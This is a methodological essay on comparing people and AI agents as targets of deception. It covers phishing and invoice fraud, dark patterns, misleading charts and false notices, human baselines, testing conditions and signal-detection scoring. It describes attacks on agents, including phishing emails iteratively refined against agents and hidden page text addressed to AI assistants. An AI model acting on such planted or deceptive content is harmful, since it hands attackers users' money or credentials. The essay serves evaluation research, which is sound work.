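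Removing careless participants is riskier. One common attention check hides an instruction at the end of a long question, where anyone who skims will miss it. On Mechanical Turk, 11% of participants were honest but failed this check, as were 41% on Prolific. Their accuracy on legitimate emails differed from that of attentive participants on both platforms, and their accuracy on phishing emails differed on Mechanical Turk. Matsuura and colleagues point out that people who don't read carefully are likely victims of phishing, so excluding them removes some of the people the study is about. The checks may also make the remaining participants more attentive than usual.

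A researcher can exclude people who did not really do the task, keep those who did it carelessly, and report the results with and without the careless group. The same distinction matters when excluding people for finishing too quickly. Nahar and colleagues dropped 88 of their 507 recruits, 25 of them for finishing within eight minutes when the typical time was about sixteen. That is reasonable in a study of whether people can recognise false answers, but a baseline for ordinary use may need to include some of those hasty readers.

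Pay also affects the consequences of a mistake. An employee who pays a fraudulent invoice may be in serious trouble, while a participant on a flat fee loses nothing. *Towards Robust Experimental Design for User Studies in Security and Privacy* recommends giving participants a main task, building in realistic risk and not priming them to think about security. In an invoice test, the researcher could give participants a reason to avoid bad payments, without mentioning fraud, by paying a bonus that depends on how much money the imaginary firm has left at the end. However, *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* notes that a laboratory differs from a normal workplace even when participants don't know what the researchers are studying.

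Uninformed participants can't give full consent, because asking whether they mind being deceived would warn them. *To Deceive or not to Deceive* points out that people behave differently when they know someone is monitoring them, but researchers who monitor people without telling them face accusations of breaking the law. *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* argues that such experiments can be ethical if the researchers minimise risks, protect privacy, let people opt out beforehand and explain everything afterwards.

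Baillon and colleagues met most of these conditions. They did not record the passwords employees typed, they analysed anonymised data, they informed the ministry's employee council, and they wrote to everyone the day after the final email. But employees learned of the experiment only after it ended, so they had no chance to opt out. Researchers testing a model can usually avoid this problem by recruiting people to manage a simulated inbox, getting their consent for a study of how people handle email, and revealing the deception at the end.

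### Borrowing a published human rate

A researcher can use a published human rate instead of testing people. Litvak did this, noting that human susceptibility in phishing simulations ranges from about 9% to 20%, and citing an industry report and a study of campaigns in several industries. In the next sentence, Litvak stated that email agents can fail at rates above 97%. Most of the gap could come from differences between the two measurements, so these figures do not establish that agents are five to ten times as gullible as people.

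The 97% is a worst case, from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, with the hurried-assistant prompt. With the cautious prompt, the same model let through less than 1% of the phishing emails. A comparable human figure would be the result from the worst-performing department on the most effective email, such as one of those that caught 30% of the staff at UC San Diego Health.

Litvak is also inconsistent about how the worst prompts came about. It, when comparing models with people, describes them as "adversarially optimized", but later says that the hurried-assistant prompt is a natural default, not an adversarial construction. If the prompt is a default, its results are relevant to ordinary office use, although one model's 97% is still not typical. If someone had designed it to make the model fail, employees in a routine simulation would be the wrong comparison.

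The tasks also differ. Litvak's agents had to say whether to proceed with the link in every email, while employees can leave an email unopened and be counted as safe in a simulation. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.47% of the emails led to a click, but recipients opened only 35% of the emails where the system tracked openings. If that share held in all the campaigns, about 35% of the opened emails led to a click. This rough estimate is nearly three times the published click rate, and it is a better match for an agent that reads every email.

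Half of the emails in Litvak's test were phishing, whereas staff at UC San Diego Health received about one simulated attack a month among their ordinary mail. The agents judged each email separately, so they could not notice the high share of phishing. People working through the same set would notice it and soon become more suspicious than employees on a normal day. An uninformed human baseline would therefore need an inbox of mostly legitimate mail rather than Litvak's set.

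The human failure rate can vary several-fold depending on what counts as failure. Litvak counts a verdict to proceed as a successful attack, but does not say which action the human rates refer to. At the university, 12.47% of emails led to a click, but only 2.99% of emails in the campaigns that asked for login details led to someone entering them. At the Dutch ministry, the figures were about a third for clicking and 22% for entering a password. The click rate is the closer match for an agent that only opens links. If the agent can also fill in forms, a researcher should let it continue to the next page and count how often it enters the password.

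Human click rates from older campaigns may also be too low for today's phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated real phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones, but those who saw AI-written phishing emails aimed at particular individuals rated them 0.36 points less suspicious than the harmless ones. The study measured suspicion rather than clicks, but its results suggest that people would fall for Litvak's AI-written emails more often than for the templates of a few years ago.

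Different figures would make the gap nearly disappear. With the plainest of Litvak's prompts, the models let through 43% of the phishing emails on average, which looks only modestly higher than the rough 35% for university staff who opened an email. Reporting this as a finding would be wrong because the emails, years and circumstances all differ, but it would be no less defensible than comparing 97% with 9% to 20%. Litvak's main result, that the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's failure rate, doesn't depend on any human figure.

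Failure rates borrowed from other studies of people can still be useful as background. For example, readers who have never seen a phishing simulation may not know that employees commonly fail them. A paper that cites such rates should say who the people were, what they knew and what counted as failure, and should give the model's typical result as well as its worst. Anyone who wants to claim that a model is more or less easily misled than people needs to test their own human group.

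### Which recent tests include people

Few recent tests of agents facing phishing, fraud or planted web evidence have such a group as part of their main comparison.

| Test | Type of deception | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Dark patterns | Agents and 29 uninformed people |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Dark patterns | Agents and 200 uninformed people |
| Winokur and colleagues | Phishing | People trained in the signs, and automatic classifiers |
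| Litvak | Phishing | Models with one another, plus a borrowed human rate |
| Tan and colleagues | Phishing | Models with one another |
| He and colleagues | Fraud by conversation | Models with one another |
| Bi and colleagues | Planted web pages | Models with one another, on clean and manipulated pages |

The two tests of dark patterns are the exceptions. Winokur and colleagues did test people, but the systems they evaluated on the same emails were phishing classifiers, which do not act on anyone's behalf.

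Researchers in this area don't seem to expect one another to include a human comparison group. Bi and colleagues compare their test with seven related tests or groups of tests on eleven features, including whether each has a clean control and whether it measures recovery from a mistake. None of the eleven features is whether people were tested. For many purposes, this omission matters little. A firm choosing between two agents, or two system prompts, needs to know which fails less often, and a human score wouldn't change the answer.

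The time required is probably part of the reason. The conversations in He and colleagues' study ran to dozens of turns, so a person could complete only a few of the 320 tasks in a sitting. A human group could instead take a random sample of the tasks, with each participant doing one or two. The resulting human rate would be less precise, but it would be for the same kind of fraud, with the same opportunities to check.

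Adding participants doesn't make a human baseline fair if the deceptive material was refined against AI agents. In Tan and colleagues' test, six agents caught every phishing email in a sample from older public collections and complied with none of them. Tan and colleagues then had an AI system revise its instructions for writing phishing emails according to how each agent responded. Of nine other agents, whose responses had not shaped the emails, four detected fewer than 10% of the new phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. People who read those emails could easily do better than the agents just because the emails were refined against AI agents. A fair comparison would also need emails refined against people, which most ethics committees would hesitate to approve.

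## Giving people and models the same materials

A researcher can send the same fraudulent invoice to an accounts clerk and an AI agent without giving them the same evidence. The clerk reads it on a monitor, where the supplier's logo looks slightly wrong and the mail program shows only the sender's name. The agent may receive plain text without the logo. That text includes the sender's full email address, the web address behind each link, and perhaps a line of white text on a white background that the clerk cannot see. If the clerk pays the invoice and the agent doesn't, the only reason may be that the agent saw the full email address.

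### When a gap in scores is not a gap in ability

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, while one who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the system slipped or lacked the knowledge.

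Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to deal with this problem. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments, infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at supported ones, which suggests that they expected the unsupported objects to fall. Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was probably not the main obstacle.

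Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair. One is to give the machine human limits. Researchers can make an image classifier call a cat a dog by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. One team required the alterations to work even after the image passed through a model of the human retina. The altered pictures of cats then looked like dogs to people too, at least in a brief glimpse.

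Another approach is to put people under the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted, but they can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the machine more often than chance. A phishing test that offers only "genuine" and "fraudulent" has the same drawback, because a clerk who would rather answer "I'd ring the supplier" has to pick one of them.

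A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and models. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a critical size. The accuracy of image classifiers seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When they chose pieces by testing classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply too. The same problem arises in reverse when people are tested on phishing emails that were refined against AI agents.

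Some gaps remained after all these adjustments. Nine image classifiers performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone concluded that this difference was real. The researchers who found it had attributed it to the networks' lack of feedback connections, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. All these experiments used image classifiers from before 2021, so they illustrate the method but provide little evidence about current models.

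Firestone's argument can be taken too far, since almost any failure can be blamed on the test conditions. Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) mentions the criticism that claims about competence cannot be disproved. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021) concluded that it was still unclear whether the differences between human and machine vision were real or came from unfair comparisons.

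Giving an agent and a clerk the same materials tests whether the agent is easier to mislead when both have the same evidence. A firm may care only about which of them would lose it more money, because if its agent pays a false invoice after the mail software removed the logo, the firm still loses the money. Testing both in their usual working conditions would show this. Either test can be worth doing, but they answer different questions.

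### Instructions, examples and practice

Lampinen re-examines a claim that people handle nested sentences better than language models do. In a sentence that begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", the next verb must be singular to agree with "boy", although the nouns on either side are plural. Lakretz and colleagues had found that models did worse than chance on sentences like this. But their human participants had first completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had no instructions or examples.

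Lampinen put a few correct sentences before each question to give the models something closer to the participants' practice. The sentences were of easier types and shared no nouns or verbs with the test. Without them, Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, chose the wrong verb 91.8% of the time in the hardest condition. Two sentences such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" cut its error rate to 19.2%, and eight cut it to 15.8%. Both rates were lower than that of people who had practised. A model a tenth of the size also did better than people, with error rates of 24.6% and 21.6%.

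Two easy example sentences can't have taught Chinchilla English grammar. Lampinen argues that the examples indicate which kind of text to produce, because a model trained on the internet has learned to continue jokes and hurried forum posts as well as careful prose. Lampinen compares testing such a model without context to shouting a question at a stranger on the street.

Lampinen also reanalysed the human results. Participants did not clearly do better than chance when they first saw the hardest type of sentence after their practice. Only 55 people completed the experiment, and each saw that type five times, so there is too little data to tell whether they improved as they went on. Other mismatches remained. The people were tested in Italian and looked for errors, while the models were tested in English and chose the next word.

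Giving models examples doesn't always close the gap between them and people. After an early version of Lampinen's paper appeared, Misra and colleagues gave models examples in a test of reasoning about the properties of things. Accuracy rose by an amount that depended on the model, but the models were still less reliable than people. Models trained to follow instructions may benefit more from a plain instruction than Chinchilla did.

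In a test of deception, a practice round can warn participants about what is being tested. A clerk who sees a fake invoice in practice, and learns that it was fake, is no longer uninformed. The practice round should therefore contain only genuine invoices and teach tasks such as how to open an attachment and how to tell when a payment is finished. The agent can have the same examples in its prompt. Feedback during the test needs similar care, because students in Jones and colleagues' study were much less likely to give in to a consistently wrong adviser if they had seen the correct answers. If people get feedback after each email while the agent starts every email afresh, only the people can learn during the test.

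Identical instructions can also mean different things to people and models. An experienced clerk asked to "process these invoices" would know to check each one against an order, but an agent may take this as an instruction to pay them. If the test is about judgement, both should be told to check. Work by Hu and Frank, cited in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, shows that a task's incidental demands can also hide what a model is able to do. For example, an agent might recognise a fraud but fail to operate the button for reporting it.

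Lampinen advises that "we should evaluate humans" as well as models. Researchers who rely on their own intuitions about human performance tend to imagine people who make no mistakes, and then fault models for falling short of that standard.

### Time, screens and answer options

*HumanVQA*, the November 2026 study of questions about images, provides the most detailed evidence on how testing conditions change a human score. Its audit covered 52 benchmark reports without a human baseline and 49 with one. Of those 49, only one gave a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The reports included 47 human scores, 40 of which were above 70%. Kang and colleagues point out that the original tests may have been careful even though the reports don't describe how they were run.

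Their own study had 153 participants. One hundred people took the main test online, each answering 240 of the 960 questions with two answer options. Another 20 took it in a laboratory, with a chin rest and a calibrated monitor, and 33 more took an online version with the benchmarks' original answer options. Participants at home matched a box on the screen to a credit card so that the images would be the same size on every monitor.

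Each participant answered questions under four viewing conditions. They saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before the image or only afterwards. A patch of visual noise followed every image, and participants could take their time answering. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 online participants and the number of models that scored higher.

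| Condition | Time with the image | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% | 13 of 20 |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% | 7 of 20 |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

Seven models therefore go from scoring above people to scoring below them, although the models and the questions stay the same. Two of the counts depend on small margins, since one model beat people by 0.2 percentage points in the cued glimpse and another by 0.1 points in free viewing.

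Unlimited time raised accuracy by 8.8 points when the question came after the image. Seeing the question first added another 5.2 points for people with unlimited time, but only 1.8 for those given a glimpse, presumably because they had no time to search. The difference between the glimpse and guided search ranged from 6.7 points on one benchmark to 24.4 on another. Image size mattered much less, with accuracy only 2.7 points higher for the largest images than for the smallest.

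The number of answer options also changed the scores. Accuracy under guided search was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% on the same 192 questions with the original two to five. Most of this drop probably reflects fewer lucky guesses, because a guess is right half the time with two options but only about a quarter of the time with the original ones. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 47% of the questions with two options and 44% with the original ones. A researcher who gives people two options and a model four could easily mistake this effect for a difference in ability.

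Some of the models' advantage may have come from seeing more detail. Each model received the image at its default resolution, while people saw it at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues looked at the questions that people got wrong under guided search but the stronger models got right. Three benchmarks made up only 30% of all the questions but 76% of these, and many of their images contain small details. A clerk who can't enlarge a scanned invoice might miss an altered digit in the same way.

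The models that generate text had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which left them little or no room to reason in writing, while people under guided search could look for as long as they wanted. Some of these models might have scored higher with more room to reason. The 20 models also ranged from small image-matching systems to Gemini-3.8-Flash, which scored 93.5%, so the count of 13 or 6 doesn't describe the strongest current models.

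Asking models to imitate people didn't reproduce the effect of viewing conditions on accuracy. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under a given condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points across the conditions, compared with 14 for people. Researchers still need to test people under time pressure to learn how well they perform.

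The study used ordinary visual questions and images that weren't designed to mislead, so it doesn't show how easily distorted charts mislead people or models. Its lesson about method still applies to tests of that kind. Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard human condition because it is closest to how models receive a question. Guided search suits a comparison of ability better than a claim about everyday deception, because someone scrolling past a bar chart whose axis starts at 90 only glimpses it and hasn't been asked a question about it. A reader who has been asked how much sales grew, and has time to look, is much more likely to check the axis.

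Effort matters as well as time. *H-ARC* warns that its average scores describe how Amazon Mechanical Turk workers perform at a particular rate of pay, and that paying only for correct answers might have changed them. For many models, the closest equivalent to effort is a setting for how much they reason before answering, and a report should say how it was set.

### Text that only a machine can see

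Some material reaches the model but not the person. Firestone notes that certain alterations to images are too small to change anything on an ordinary display, so the image people see doesn't contain them. Similarly, an agent that reads a web page's code may receive hidden text that a shopper, or an agent working from screenshots, probably won't see.

Suppose 20 of the 100 tricks in a test are lines of hidden text. People can't fall for those 20, so they start with a large advantage in the overall score. The researcher could make the text visible to everyone, which would test whether people and the agent judge it differently. But a line addressed to AI assistants would look odd to a shopper and might put the shopper on guard. A simpler solution is to report hidden text separately, as a risk with no human rate, and to compare people with the agent on the other 80.

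Removing clues can distort a comparison too. If the agent gets only the text of an email, it can't notice a badly copied logo or an unusual layout. The researcher could give the agent an image of the email, or give people only the text. The second option would make the evidence equal, but the test would no longer show how clerks deal with real email.

### Knowledge, tools and permission to ask

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people under the same conditions as AI systems, with the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools. Recent tests have done this in quite different ways.

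One way is to take tools away from people. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) are meant to be easy for people, and the models it tested had no tools. Four people therefore tried each of 315 candidate questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without search engines, calculators, copy and paste or AI. They answered 80.3% correctly. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four people had answered correctly, and narrowed the set further. On the remaining 136 questions, the same people's answers were 90.8% correct.

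The second figure is higher partly because those same answers were used to choose which questions to keep. Choosing questions this way is reasonable for a test of whether models can do what people find easy. In a test of deception, it would mean discarding every fake invoice that fooled at least two of four clerks, and the results would then understate how often clerks are fooled.

Other researchers give people the tools the AI system has. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build other AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task with an AI coding assistant and a flexible four-hour limit. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, 24 experts had the same time, computing budget and coding model as the AI systems. But they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, since that was the skill being tested. An invoice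 test could follow the same rule by letting people search the web and look up suppliers, but not ask a chatbot whether an invoice is genuine.

Background knowledge is harder to equalise. *TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they saw their task. In a test with invoices, the clerk is more likely to have the advantage, for example from knowing that a certain supplier always bills at the end of the month. If the company is invented, as in Winokur and colleagues' phishing test, neither side has such knowledge, but real employees do, and it helps protect them. Giving both sides a file of past invoices would restore some of it. In a test with news stories, a model without a search tool may reject a true story simply because the event happened after its training ended.

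People and agents also need the same ways to avoid a decision. In *AppSci-Bench*, human participants could question the simulated business user whose problem they were solving. Being able to ask matters more when the material may be false, since the sensible response to a doubtful invoice is often to check with someone. If the agent can write to its user but people have only "pay" and "reject" buttons, people must guess when the agent could ask. Whoever answers should also give both the same information. If the agent is told "Yes, we ordered that" and a clerk is told "I'm not sure, use your judgement", they are deciding on different evidence.

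### What the STREAM standard requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for company reports on whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, but most of its rules for human baselines would work for other tests. A report must at least describe the participants and the resources they had, and give their scores and the time they were allowed. For full credit, it must also explain how the researchers motivated the participants, how long the participants spent on a typical question and how uncertain the scores are.

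The standard requires a company with no human baseline to explain why and offer some other comparison. It accepts that testing people can be too costly, illegal or unsafe, or that it may be uninformative, for instance when older models already far exceed experts. It also requires details of how the evaluators prompted the model, what tools it had and, for full credit, the limits on its time or output. Readers need these details, along with those about the human test, to judge whether people and the model worked under the same conditions.

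STREAM warns that a human group tested under poor conditions may score too low, which would make a model's knowledge look more dangerous than it is. In a test of whether an agent can be misled, poor conditions would instead make the agent look safer than it is, because bored or rushed participants will fall for more tricks and a gullible agent will look normal by comparison. A company that wants its agent to look safe therefore benefits if the human participants are careless.

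Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped to write the STREAM standard, checked three company reports against it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The reports, which date from spring 2025 and predated STREAM, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were each met partly or fully by at least one report for some test, and the other seven were met by none. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. No report fully described how the evaluators had drawn out the model's abilities, so readers could not have checked whether people and models had comparable help.

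The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But they note that one expert score came from a harder version of a virology test, in which the experts had to pick every correct answer while the model had to pick only one.

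Results for two OpenAI models suggest how much this could matter. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on the version with one correct answer. On the harder version, which also had a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version didn't show the difference between the two models, and giving it to a model but not to experts would overstate the model's performance relative to theirs.

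Three reports on one subject can't represent the whole industry, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, so reports from 2026 may be better.

### Conditions to report

STREAM covers tests of knowledge, so it has no entries for hidden text or for permission to ask. A comparison that uses misleading material should report the following for both people and the model:

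- the full instructions, including the model's system prompt and any mention of deception
- any examples, practice or feedback, and whether they included a deception
- the time allowed and the time taken, or the model's limits on reasoning and output
- the form of the material, such as a screenshot, plain text or page code, with the screen size, the resolution and whether people could zoom in
- anything that only one side could see, such as hidden text or a logo
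- relevant background knowledge, including whether companies and events were real and when the model's training data ended
- the tools available and how often each side used them
- the possible responses, including asking for help and declining to act
- the number of participants, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and any people or test items they removed

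## Scoring how far people and models are misled

The simplest score that works for both people and models is susceptibility, the error rate with misleading material minus the error rate on the clean control. In the warranty example, this subtraction separated the effect of the ticked box from the errors the agent made at checkouts anyway.

Real results are harder to interpret. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) compared the average accuracy of 19 models from 2023 and 2024 with published human scores on CALVI and CHARTOM, two chart-reading tests designed for people.

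| Test | Who | Clean charts | Misleading charts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | People | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| CALVI | Models | 52% | 24% | 28 points |
| CHARTOM | People | 89% | 49% | 40 points |
| CHARTOM | Models | 48% | 22% | 26 points |

People scored higher than the models on every set of charts, but they also lost more points when the charts were misleading. Measured in points, the models were therefore less susceptible, but their scores had little room to fall. Across all 143 misleading charts in the study, which included a third set of real examples, the models averaged 26.4%, and guessing would have earned 25.6%. Measured as a share of the score on clean charts, the drop was larger for the models, which lost 54% of their correct answers on both tests, while people lost 51% on CALVI and 45% on CHARTOM. A conclusion that depends on how the drop is calculated is weak evidence,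 and a paper should report the error rates on both clean and misleading charts so that readers can see the problem.

CALVI's 15 clean charts are also a weak control because they are not versions of its 45 misleading ones. Some of the drop in scores on the misleading charts may just reflect harder questions. CHARTOM pairs each question with both a clean and a misleading chart.

### Charts drawn twice from the same data

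Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, drew 800 charts twice, once faithfully and once with a single distortion. They used eight types of distortion, with 100 pairs of each, including upside-down axes, three-dimensional pie charts and shortened axes, which leave out part of the scale. Both charts in a pair came with the same question and the same seven ordered answers, and a script calculated the correct answer from the data. One pair showed the revenues of two football clubs, and the question was how large the difference was, with no hint of a trick. The true difference was about 15%, so option 3 was correct, but the distorted chart's shortened axis made it look much larger.

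Their Deception Score applies the clean-control subtraction to ordered answers. If G is the number of the correct option, O the model's answer to the original chart and M its answer to the misleading one, each pair contributes

|M − G| − |O − G|

and the score is the average over all pairs. A model that picks option 4 on the faithful chart and option 6 on the misleading one, when option 3 is correct, is one step off and then three steps off, so the distortion adds 2. In an earlier version of the test, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, counted a model as misled whenever its two answers differed. That would include a model whose answer happened to move from wrong to right. Under the newer score, such a change counts in the model's favour.

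The ten models, all from 2024 or 2025, scored from 0.099 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.638 (Qwen3-VL 8B). Upside-down axes had the largest effect. They moved eight models' answers roughly two to two and a half options further from the correct one, but moved the two Gemini models' answers by less than half an option.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model reads charts well. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 0.251, much lower than the larger model in its family, and it scored exactly zero on shortened axes and dual axes. It may have read the faithful and misleading versions equally well, or it may have given the same answer whatever the chart looked like. Readers need the error on the faithful charts to tell which, and Mahbub and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the score.

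Judging a remedy also requires knowing the accuracy on clean charts. Tonglet and colleagues had three models turn each chart into a table, and a text-only model then answered from the table alone. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points, but for two of the models accuracy on clean charts fell significantly, by as much as 8.5 points. If a model gains 15 points on misleading charts and loses 8 on clean ones, the gap between them shrinks by 23 points, but 8 of those points come from doing worse on clean charts.

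Neither version of the test by Mahbub and colleagues includes people. Someone who sees both versions of a chart will probably notice the trick, so researchers who add people would have to show each participant only one version of each chart, though they can show a model both in separate conversations.

### Discernment and response bias

Subtracting errors works for charts because the correct answer is the same in both versions. The clean version of a false notice is a genuine one, which the reader should act on, so the correct answer changes and the score has to count genuine notices wrongly rejected as well as false notices wrongly accepted. Signal detection theory, which began in the psychology of the senses, accounts for both kinds of error. Many studies now apply it to false information, including *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*.

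The theory supposes that every notice arouses some amount of suspicion. False notices arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, since some frauds look ordinary and some genuine notices look odd. A person rejects any notice that arouses more suspicion than a threshold. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how much more suspicion false notices arouse than genuine ones on average, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, describes where the threshold lies.

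Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but both quantities follow from two rates. Let H be the share of false notices that someone rejects (hits) and F the share of genuine notices that they reject (false alarms). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With these definitions, a higher d′ means better discernment, a negative c means a lean towards rejecting, and a positive c means a lean towards accepting.

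Suppose that people reject 60% of false notices and 20% of true ones, while a model rejects 85% and 50%.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| False notices rejected (H) | 60% | 85% |
| True notices rejected (F) | 20% | 50% |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 1.036 |
| z(F) | −0.842 | 0 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.095 | 1.036 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.294 | −0.518 |

The false notices fool the model 15% of the time and people 40% of the time, but the model is no better at telling false notices from true ones; it just rejects more of both. If people were as good at telling them apart as they are now but used the model's threshold for rejecting a notice, they would reject about 86% of the false notices and 49% of the true ones, almost exactly as the model does.

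Whether the model's higher rejection rate is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10 of 1,000 notices were false, people would accept 4 false ones and reject 198 true ones, while the model would accept 1 or 2 false ones and reject 495 true ones. A bank might accept the extra wrong rejections for large transfers, but people probably wouldn't want them from an assistant that manages their calendar.

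Instructions seem to change a model's threshold more easily than its discernment. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on telling harmful requests from harmless ones, counting refusal as rejection. Across eight types of system prompt, average d′ (discernment) varied only from 2.25 to 2.46. Average c (threshold) ranged from 0.302, with prompts that stressed refusing, to 0.553, with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction between those two. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, although the three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

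*Represented but misread* (2026) likewise concludes that the threshold depends on both the model and its prompt. A value of c measured under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of the same model's threshold under another, and the same is presumably true of people given different instructions. According to *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), temperature, the setting for how random a model's output is, can change both quantities at once, so a report needs to state it.

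### Traps in the calculation

The sign of c depends on which answer the researcher treats as positive. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, a negative c means a lean towards answering "true", the opposite of its meaning in the table above. Researchers should therefore state the direction of the lean in words.

A score of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual remedy, which Gupta and Tanwisuth apply, is the log-linear correction. In its standard form, it adds half a rejection to each count and one to each total, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21. When people see fewer items than the model, this correction gives them a lower d′ for the same perfect score. Someone who sorts 20 false and 20 true notices perfectly gets a d′ of about 4.0, while a model that sorts 1,000 of each perfectly gets about 6.6. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the model on sets of the same size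 as each person's.

Combining everyone's answers before calculating d′ also distorts the result, making people look worse at telling true from false than they are. If two people each have a d′ of 2, but one is very trusting and the other very suspicious, their combined hit and false-alarm rates are about 74% and 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. This affects the human baseline because a group of people usually has a mixture of thresholds, whereas one model under one prompt has a single threshold. It is better to calculate d′ for each person and then average the results.

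The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among false notices as among true ones. If participants rate items on a scale, researchers can instead use the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require assumptions about how suspicion is distributed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher credibility rating than a randomly chosen false one, and guessing gives 0.5. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* uses the AUC for people's ratings of conspiracy claims.

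No scoring formula can correct for wrong labels. Before writing the false notices for *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan and colleagues had models generate more than 10,000 supposedly misleading stories, and another model accepted those that seemed credible and likely to spread. Two people checked 150 of the accepted stories and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. A model would therefore have been right to believe nearly all of them. For this reason, Kanaan and colleagues treat the ratings of these stories as a comparison between two kinds of text, and they wrote the 196 false notices separately.

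### Rating a notice and acting on it

Kanaan and colleagues used those notices to compare how credible a model rated a notice with what it did next. Each model gave its rating, from 1 to 7, before it received a user's request to act on the notice.

| Model | Acted on false notices | Acted on false notices it had rated 3 or lower | Acted correctly on genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 63% | 96% |
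| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 27% | 89% |

Low ratings did little to stop the models from acting. Adding spelling mistakes, all-caps text and other signs of a scam to the notices lowered the average rating by about one point, but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. The user's request had a much larger effect. When the user forwarded the notice and its details and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion, so the models were mostly acting less often.

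Some of this behaviour is more reasonable than it sounds. Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on none of the 79 false notices about payments and login details, but on 48% of the 117 about schedules, places and procedures, which it gave an average rating of 1.7. The model lacked the information to check many of the second group. A human assistant who doubts that a meeting has moved may still change the calendar if the boss asks, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. Nobody gave these notices to human assistants, so it is unknown how often they would act on them.

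A warning can also affect ratings and actions differently. The warning that made Gemini-3.6-Flash reject so many genuine notices improved the AUC of the credibility ratings for all five models, but there is no sign that it improved Gemini's choice of which notices to act on. If every failure to act counts as a rejection, H rises from 71% to 93% and F from 11% to 52%, so c moves from 0.34 to −0.76, a large shift towards rejecting. Discernment falls from 1.78 to 1.43, though with 196 notices of each kind a fall of that size could be due to chance.

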